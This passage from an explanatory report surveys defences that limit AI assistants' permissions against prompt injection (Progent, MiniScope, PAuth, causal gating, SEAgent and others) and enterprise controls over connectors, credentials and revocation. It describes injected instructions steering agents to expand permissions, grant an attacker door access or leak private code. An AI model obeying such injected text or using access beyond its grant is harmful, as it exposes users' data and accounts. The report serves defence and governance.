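which means that T′ contains nothing outside T. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, makes the comparison. A misled model therefore can't add a permission unnoticed, but the solver can't tell whether the task really needs the permission. In step 2 the assistant needed more permissions because an email said so, and an attacker's request would arrive in the same way. Whoever approves the changes has to tell the two apart.

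Progent cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o served as the assistant and also wrote the rules. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. The researchers doubted that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

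In these tests, Progent approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how well the rule-writing model resisted the injections, not the protection that approval would add. When the rules stayed fixed after the user's request, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the rules.

Progent also helped when the model already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the assistant, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

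### Permissions worked out from the request

Many services accept only OAuth scopes and have no way to apply rules about arguments. MiniScope looks for the narrowest set of existing scopes that will do the job:

1. It learns from each service's public documentation which API methods each scope permits.
2. The assistant submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to call.
3. A solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
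4. The user approves any scope that MiniScope hasn't already granted, either once, for the session or permanently.
5. MiniScope checks each call and attaches the user's real credential only if a granted scope covers it.

In the third step, the solver minimises

Σ cost(v) × x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and every method in the plan needs at least one selected scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately wouldn't always give the best result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one route through the scopes can authorise 24 of the 37 methods.

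Counting methods is a crude way to measure privilege. A scope that allows one deletion method counts as narrower than a scope that allows three kinds of reading. By this measure, Google Calendar's scope for reading public events is broader than its scope for reading events in general, because it supports more methods. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's answer is the only possible minimum. If two sets of scopes tie, or differ only in which data they expose, a company can't decide which to grant by minimality alone.

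Using the solver was still more reliable than asking a language model to pick the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope's evaluation didn't measure attacks. If an email with injected instructions adds a deletion to the plan, MiniScope prompts the user to approve the extra scope, and the user has to notice the problem. MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within scopes the user has already granted.

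Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on ChatGPT's and Claude's real connectors, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods but needed only 32. Its Gmail and calendar scopes allowed changes and deletions, although both connectors were labeled read-only. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope with the same problem. The companies may have changed these settings since 2025, but an administrator could repeat the check using only public documentation.

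A scope can allow bank transfers, but it can't limit them to "a quarter of my card balance". Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose PAuth, a system in which each service works out for itself which call the user's request implies. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000. The card company and the bank each receive the request, signed by the user, and use a language model to translate it into a formula. The card company returns a signed balance of $1,200. The bank verifies the signature, confirms that the balance exceeds $1,000, and accepts a transfer of a quarter of it, $300, to the card company. If the assistant tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, the bank asks the user first.

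The researchers extended AgentDojo with shopping tasks and tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 altered calls, which had a changed value, used a different tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted every legitimate task and stopped every altered call to ask the user. This is good evidence that the comparison works, but weaker evidence of how often users would see such questions, because the tasks were designed to be unambiguous.

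PAuth also can't predict text that a model will write. If an employee asked an assistant to email a customer a summary of a ticket, the mail service would have no formula for the summary and would require approval. Much of what companies want from assistants involves text like this.

### Hiding tools until they are needed

Progent refuses a forbidden call after the model has attempted it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide risky tools so that the model can't attempt the call at all. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorisation it requires. Software then searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

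score = number of tools + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The company sets λ according to how many extra steps it will accept to avoid a risky one. The model sees only the next tool in the sequence, and a risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has established that its use is authorised. For example, "send email" appears only after an earlier step has confirmed the recipient.

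Iyer and Babu tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, on their own benchmark of 100 simulated tools. With an earlier filter that hid unneeded tools but ignored risk, 25% of attacks got the model to call a dangerous tool, compared with none with the new method.

The 25% was the same for all seven models because 20 of the 80 test tasks contained a risky shortcut that the earlier filter exposed. The experiment therefore confirms that a model can't call a tool it can't see, but shows little about how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. The researchers didn't run the seven models with every tool visible.

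The protection also depends on where the authorisation comes from. In the benchmark, reading an email can count as confirming its recipient, because the software is assumed to take the address from verified metadata and ignore the message text. When Iyer and Babu let hostile text supply the confirmation, the defence failed. The method also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is visible, so an attacker could still influence the content of an authorised email.

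### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL also fixes the plan before reading any outside text. One model writes the plan as code, and a second processes outside text but doesn't choose the actions. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that standard security tools can trace how data moves through the plan because it is code.

Hostile text can still change the data used in the plan, as in the earlier example of the emailed company report. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL carried out the planned steps in the right order and gave the attacker access. An assistant that takes a customer's new email address from a support ticket could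 fail in the same way. According to Sharma and colleagues, CaMeL can also apply rules about where untrusted data may go. A suitable rule might have prevented the smart-home attack, but someone would have had to write it.

Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever the model decides. A person or a model first labels each tool by how sensitive it is and whether its results may contain unfiltered outside text. As the assistant works, SEAgent records in a graph which tools have passed information to the assistant. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules. One rule forbids sensitive changes after the assistant has read unfiltered outside text, even if other steps came between.

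SEAgent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. The test of how much legitimate work it allowed used a different benchmark, API-Bank, where it wrongly flagged only two tasks. Both involved reading Wikipedia and then using a medical tool.

That split makes the result hard to judge, because the rule that stops attacks would also stop some ordinary work. In the redesigned help desk, the assistant reads a customer's ticket and then corrects the customer's record. SEAgent would probably treat the ticket as unfiltered outside text and the correction as a sensitive change, so it would block the correction. It would also refuse the homeowner's request if the message contained her daughter's real ID. A company could set the rule to ask the user instead, but the assistant would ask about every correction.

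### Making extra privilege cost something

Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege in October 2026. An assistant starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily add more during a task, up to a limit its owner sets. Each added permission expires automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. The model can see how much of the budget each option would use before it chooses.

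The cost per minute is

s × Σ h × w

where the sum covers every borrowed permission:

- w is the power of the permission. The paper's example uses 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- h starts at 1 and rises when the assistant makes repeated requests.
- s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, in this case Willison's three conditions for stealing data. It is 1.5 with one condition present and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

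Suppose a coding assistant has read public comments, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a failing build. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository also gives the assistant a way to send data out, so read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An assistant that borrowed read access for 14 minutes, then both permissions for six, would use 93 units. Holding both for the full 20 minutes would use 240.

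The paper also simulates an attack in which an injected instruction tells the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, but the system refuses the request that would let it publish the code.

These figures are illustrative, and the researchers chose settings that would make the behaviour visible. Nobody has yet tested whether models shown the costs would choose lower-cost options. The earlier experiment with privilege labels suggests that some would, though not reliably. The hard limits don't depend on the model's choices, but they work only if every route to a service passes through the system. A token left on a user's computer, like the one in the PocketOS accident, would bypass it.

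### What the protection costs

| System | Effect on legitimate work | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | About as many tasks completed as without it | 6% of rule changes would need approval |
| MiniScope | Not part of the evaluation | 1–6% slower, with approval prompts for 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests |
| PAuth | All 100 tasks accepted | Each service needs a language model and sees the user's full request |
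| Causal gating | All tasks that needed a risky action completed | 17% more text for the model to process |
| SEAgent | 68–75% of calls correct, against 63–79% without it | Similar time in single requests, but two to three times as long in short conversations |
| Elastic least privilege | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

The table can't show which system is best because the researchers used different models, tasks and attacks, and "blocked" can mean either a refusal or a question to the user. Even the two AgentDojo results can't be compared directly, because Shi and colleagues measured completed tasks on the same benchmark as the attacks, while Ji and colleagues did not.

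Comparisons within one study are more useful, and they show that a badly placed limit can interfere with legitimate tasks. Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps each application's tools apart. It stopped more than 99% of attacks on AgentDojo. But on API-Bank it got only 37% of calls right in tasks that needed several tools, and flagged 18% of legitimate two-tool tasks as attacks. Shi and colleagues found that an approach that chose whole tools in advance, without looking at their arguments, completed fewer tasks and let more attacks through than Progent did.

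Performance also depends on the system's settings. When Iyer and Babu lowered the penalty λ from 2 to 0.5, their system blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky action, because it chose the short, risky route and then refused to authorise it.

### Who decides what the task needs?

Each system relies on something else to determine what an assistant may do. Progent relies on a language model, MiniScope on each service's documentation, PAuth on the services themselves, and causal gating and SEAgent on labels. Two people labelled the 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's benchmark and gave a tool the higher risk level when they disagreed. That is manageable for 100 tools, but a company with many connectors would have thousands of actions to label, and the labels would go out of date as vendors changed the actions.

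A model that writes the rules can be misled in much the same way as the assistant. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its restrictions, and that handwritten rules are prone to error. PAuth reduces the risk of manipulation by giving its translating model only the user's request and the list of tools, so outside text can't influence the translation. The translation may still be wrong, but most mistakes should lead to an unnecessary question, because PAuth asks the user about any unexpected call.

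Ambiguous requests cause problems for all these systems. "Triage these tickets" could mean labelling them, answering them or closing duplicates, and each reading gives a different T. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the assistant restate the task for the user to confirm. This might work well for a payment, but it would be tedious for tasks whose details emerge only during the work.

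Several designs ask a person to decide when the software is unsure, which brings back the problem of consent fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding assistant approved 93% of permission prompts, though many of those approvals were probably correct.

An assistant can still do harm when its permissions are correct. A company might cap payments at $500, but if an employee asks the assistant to pay $100, a payment of $499 is still wrong. PAuth was built to catch this, but a misleading summary or a poor choice between two permitted suppliers is much harder to catch. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks in which an attacker persuades the assistant to prefer one valid option over another.

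### Outside the laboratory

MiniScope's evaluation came closest to real enterprise connectors. It used the actual permission structures of Outlook, Slack, Google Drive and seven other applications, but a language model generated the requests and simulated some of the users. Shi and colleagues added Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building assistants, and to the coding assistant OpenHands. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each, but the tools still connected to AgentDojo's simulated services. None of these evaluations measured attacks and completed work in a company's live systems.

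Progent can run as a proxy, which lets a company add it without changing the assistant's code. The proxy checks only calls that pass through it, so it doesn't cover tools built into the assistant. Developers can cover those tools too by building Progent into the assistant itself.

Products already use simpler controls. Zhu and colleagues report that in late 2025 Claude asked users to approve each call to a custom MCP server, while the ready-made connectors in Claude and ChatGPT asked for permission once, when the user connected them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building assistants and found that they controlled which tools an assistant had, but did not by default check whether each call was authorised.

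## How can an organisation see, limit and withdraw what it has granted?

Most companies have to manage assistants with the controls in products they already own. To use those controls well, an administrator has to know which assistants exist and what each can access. The list may be long. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million assistants in Agent 365, its management product, since May.

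### What an inventory has to record

To judge risk, the administrator needs to see each assistant's connections, the account behind each connection, the actions switched on and the people who can use it, as well as its name and owner. With the token's scopes, the administrator can then work out the assistant's effective permissions and what access each user gains through it.

An entry for Priya's records assistant, from the earlier example, might look like this:

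| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Priya, sales manager |
| Connection | Customer database |
| Account used | Priya's, for every caller |
| Actions | Look up a customer |
| Shared with | Tom |
| Called by other assistants | Tom's staff assistant, open to the whole company |
| Last used | Today |
| Last reviewed | Never |

Without the row about other assistants, the entry would look harmless, because Priya and Tom can both read all 50,000 records anyway.

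Microsoft's Power Platform Inventory shows administrators the owner and recent use of each assistant across the company's environments. Agent 365 now also covers assistants on other companies' platforms, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce, according to a November announcement in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026). These tools can list only what the platforms have recorded. The token that the PocketOS assistant found on a user's computer would probably not have appeared in any inventory, because nobody had given it to the assistant.

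### Why the logs mislead

Suppose the database logs 400 lookups under Priya's name in one day, but colleagues using her assistant made 388 of them. If one of the records leaks, an investigator will suspect Priya first. The log also hides unusual behaviour. An employee who looks up 300 customers he has never dealt with would stand out under his own name, but not under an account that makes hundreds of lookups every day.

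To find the real caller, the investigator has to match the database's log with the assistant's conversation log, often by time alone. That works if only one person was using the assistant, but not if five people asked questions within the same few seconds. If both systems recorded the same request number, the investigator could use it to identify the caller. When one assistant calls another, the investigator needs a third log, and Zenity found that Copilot Studio's activity tab left out calls from connected assistants.

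Giving an assistant its own identity solves part of the problem. Microsoft's Autopilot, a personal assistant that began reaching early-access customers in November, has its own directory identity and a named manager. Its actions appear in the logs under its own name, so an investigator can tell them from its manager's. If many people share an assistant, however, the log must also record who made each request.

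Security staff seem to know that their records have gaps. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an assistant takes. The 49% may be too high, because a respondent could count a log full of makers' names as a complete audit trail. The article's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security company with an interest in the subject.

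### Three mistakes that outlast their makers

Microsoft's February 2026 security post, which described the help desk assistant that anyone with the link could use, lists ten common misconfigurations. Seven of them are:

- sharing an assistant with the whole company or a very large group
- requiring no sign-in
- sending web requests directly to a service, without a connector
- letting the model choose who receives an email
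- storing passwords or keys in the assistant's own logic
- leaving MCP tools in place without reviewing them
- giving the model no instructions about its purpose

The remaining three (maker authentication, dormant connections and orphaned assistants) matter most for inherited permissions because they leave an employee's authority in place when nobody has a reason to use it any more.

Microsoft supplies ready-made searches for its Defender security software that find published assistants using maker-provided credentials (also called maker authentication). A separate search finds MCP tools that use them. A match isn't always a mistake, because older event triggers support only these credentials. The administrator has to compare the maker's rights with those of the people who can reach the assistant, including outsiders who can send it email.

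A dormant assistant or connection is one that nobody uses. Microsoft's searches flag published assistants after 30 days without use, and other searches find unused actions and idle connections that hold a maker's credentials. The 30-day rule would wrongly flag an assistant used only to prepare a quarterly report. Microsoft points out that a dormant published assistant can still be a risk, because people can still call it and its actions may still run with elevated rights.

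An orphaned assistant has no active owner, usually because its owner has left the company or the company has disabled her account. The assistant may keep answering questions and reading data, but nobody is responsible for noticing when it is no longer needed.

One assistant can easily have all three faults, for example when an employee builds it on her own account, the project ends, and she leaves. Microsoft says it repeatedly sees such configurations in real companies, though it gives no figures for how common each one is. It advises administrators to ask the owner whether the assistant is still needed, find a new owner if necessary, and quarantine assistants they intend to retire. Quarantining an assistant before deleting it is sensible because somebody in another department may depend on it.

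### What connector policies leave open

A connector policy sets which connectors people may use in an environment. For example, an administrator might allow Outlook and SharePoint but block Dropbox. These policies also cover MCP servers. Microsoft also offers advanced connector policies, which it says apply at every stage of building assistants, apps and flows.

A policy that restricts only connectors leaves a gap, because an assistant that can send web requests to any address may reach a blocked service's API directly. Microsoft therefore recommends restricting the action that sends such requests, for example by allowing it in development environments and blocking it where employees use finished assistants.

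Bargury objects that a connector policy determines which services people can connect to, but not who may use a connection afterwards. If a company allows the SQL Server connector, a maker can still share her database credential with thousands of colleagues. Blocking the connector prevents this, but also stops everyone from building anything useful with SQL Server. According to Bargury, Microsoft responded to his research by saying that companies worried about shared SQL credentials should block SQL.

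The block applied to apps and workflows but not to the stored connections they use, which is how the guest in Bargury's demonstration got past it. In November 2023 Microsoft began preventing people from creating connections that a policy forbids. Bargury wrote in May 2024 that older connections still worked, and that each time a policy was tightened, more forbidden connections would be left working.

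Microsoft's advice is reasonable for services that no maker needs, but Bargury is right that a list of permitted services doesn't address credential sharing in the services makers use every day. Microsoft has since added controls for the credentials themselves, which suggests it came to see the need for them too.

### Restricting actions and audiences

Administrators can also block individual actions. In Copilot Studio they can, for example, block "send email" and keep the rest of the Outlook connector. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes similar settings in Claude and ChatGPT. In Claude, administrators can allow a tool, require approval for it or block it. In ChatGPT, they can allow all of an app's actions, only those that read data, or a custom selection.

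A read-only tool can still leak private information. A search tool, for example, has to send the search terms to the service, so whoever controls that service can read any private information the model puts in them. Two settings that are each sensible can also be unsafe together, as in the Supabase demonstration. PromptArmor gives the example of an assistant that can read a company's internal articles in Confluence and reply to customers' support tickets in Zendesk.

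Sharing limits restrict who can use or edit an assistant. Ferreira's *Control how agents are shared* reproduces Microsoft's list of options. Administrators can stop makers from giving others the right to edit an assistant, stop them from sharing it with groups, or cap the number of individuals who may chat with it. Microsoft explains that these rules apply when somebody tries to share an assistant, and that people who already have access keep it. If an assistant already had 5,000 users, a new cap of 20 would not remove any of them. A cap also doesn't change what each person can access through the assistant, so one contractor with access to Priya's assistant could read as many records as a whole department could.

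### The switch that blocks maker-provided credentials

Administrators can remove the option to use maker-provided credentials. This control entered preview in September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026). Microsoft scheduled general release for 25 August 2026, according to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio.

Turning on the block changes every tool of every assistant in the environment, including assistants already in use. Microsoft warns that the change is immediate, though the setting may take a minute to spread. Starting with their next conversation, callers who lack the necessary rights can no longer get help from the assistant. For many assistants that is the purpose of the change, but it may surprise a department that relied on the maker's access without knowing it.

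The switch also stops unattended assistants, even those given a stored API key, because it blocks every type of stored credential.

The setting covers a whole environment or a group of environments, so a company could keep its unattended assistants in a separate environment, with few makers and strict sharing limits, and block maker-provided credentials everywhere else. The separate environment would have to be outside any group that has the block, because a group's setting overrides that of its members. Before turning on the block, an administrator could run Microsoft's search for maker authentication and ask the owner of each assistant it finds whether anyone is present when that assistant runs.

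Some unattended assistants may soon not need a maker's account. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced that makers could build Copilot Studio assistants that have their own accounts for recurring work. Someone still has to decide what each account is allowed to do.

### Has safe sharing arrived?

Microsoft has also planned a narrower control called safe sharing. It would stop a maker from sharing an assistant or flow that relies on her credentials, though she could presumably still use it herself. This would address Bargury's criticism more directly than a connector policy does, and it should be less disruptive than the switch.

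A notice republished by itelio gave 24 July 2026 as the start of the public preview of safe sharing, which checks for credential oversharing when a maker designs, publishes or shares an assistant. Microsoft's release plan and its roadmap entry, *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026), both scheduled general availability for September, and the roadmap entry still listed the feature as "in development" during the summer. The release notes that Releasebot collected from late September to mid-November include other Copilot Studio features but no general release of safe sharing. Those notes mostly cover Microsoft's wider Copilot products, so the omission doesn't prove a delay. Until Microsoft confirms a release, companies shouldn't rely on safe sharing as a finished control.

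### Why one review is not enough

Even if an administrator reviews a connector carefully before approving it, that review may be out of date a month later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the two assistants' connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed in some way, and connectors that were already live gained 1,686 tools.

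Dropbox's connector changed in several ways at once:

| | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes listed | 0 | 8 |

Anyone who approved the Dropbox connector in May approved no tools marked as able to delete or overwrite files, but by the end of June the connector had four such tools. The scope figures are harder to interpret. A connector can't do much with a Dropbox account without some permission, so the count of zero scopes may mean only that the connector hadn't yet listed them.

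Many of the other changes were less serious. Some of the 931 connectors only had a tool description rewritten, although that can affect when a model calls the tool. PromptArmor found that 21 connectors, under 1% of the total, went from entirely read-only to having at least one tool that writes. Another 283 began supplying instructions directly to the model after ChatGPT introduced a field for them.

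The 37% can't be read as a steady rate for all connectors. The two catalogues together held 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so many of those in the study probably arrived partway through and had less time to change. On the other hand, both companies were expanding their catalogues quickly, and connectors may settle down as they mature. If 37% did change every six weeks, and each change were independent of the last, about 63% would change between one quarterly review and the next:

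1 − 0.63^(13/6) ≈ 0.63

The true share would probably be lower, because changes cluster. PromptArmor counted 310 at Datadog alone, while most connectors did not change at all.

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, which gives it a reason to make them sound alarming. A company could check for them without the service by saving the list of tools it approved from an MCP server and having ordinary code report any difference. That would catch a new delete tool, but not a change inside the vendor's server that left a tool's name and description the same.

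Some products can also hold back new tools until someone has reviewed them. An administrator who makes a custom selection of an app's actions in ChatGPT can choose whether to allow all actions added later, only read-only ones, or none. Allowing none is the safest choice, but it requires a review whenever employees want a new action. Allowing only read-only actions depends on the labels staying correct, and PromptArmor recorded 12 existing tools whose label changed from read-only to write.

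Many companies haven't completed even a first review of permissions. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. It found that 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools. Only 22% had a formal policy on what assistants may access, and 9% let an assistant inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

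The same survey found that 83% of respondents were confident they knew who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could give an outside auditor a complete access report within an hour. More than half (55%) would need a day or longer. A company may understand its permissions well without being able to produce a report in an hour, but an administrator who needs a day to list who has access can't quickly work out what a compromised assistant could reach. Syskit, which ran the survey, sells governance software for Microsoft 365.

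### What happens when a grant ends

Several systems may hold part of a grant, and withdrawing it from one of them can leave the others working:

| Step | What it normally stops | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a person from the assistant's audience | That person's direct use | Access through another assistant |
| Remove an action from the assistant | That assistant's use of the action | The connection, and anything else that uses it |
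| Delete the connection | Apps, flows and assistants that rely on it | The approval recorded at the service, and any copied token |
| Revoke the approval at the service | New access tokens | Tokens already issued, until they expire |
| Disable the employee's company account | Sign-ins through the company's directory | Stored passwords, API keys and separate accounts with outside services |

Access tokens can keep working after the approval behind them is withdrawn, because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether the sign-in server still lists the approval as valid. This matters little if an access token lasts only a few minutes, so the refresh token is the more important one to cancel.

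Suppose Priya leaves the company, and the IT department disables her account at five o'clock on Friday. If her records assistant reaches the customer database through the company's directory, with tokens that last an hour, it will stop working by six. Tom's staff assistant will then fail whenever someone asks about a customer. If Priya instead entered a database username and password when she built the connection, both assistants will keep working. Neither result is quite what the IT department wanted when it disabled her account.

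When an assistant breaks this way, staff may be under pressure to restore it quickly. Somebody might re-enable Priya's account, which would leave a former employee's credentials in use, or reconnect the assistant through the account of a manager who has even broader rights. Making Tom the owner isn't a complete fix, because it doesn't necessarily change the account the connection uses. Service accounts avoid the interruption because they stay active when employees leave, but this also means that departures don't prompt a review of what those accounts can do.

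It is safer to start before Priya leaves, by finding everything that uses her connections, moving the assistants people still need to a suitable account, and quarantining the rest. The administrator can then revoke the approvals at each service, change any passwords or keys Priya stored, and delete the old connections. The database's log is then useful again, because any request in Priya's name after her tokens have expired means that something still holds her credentials.
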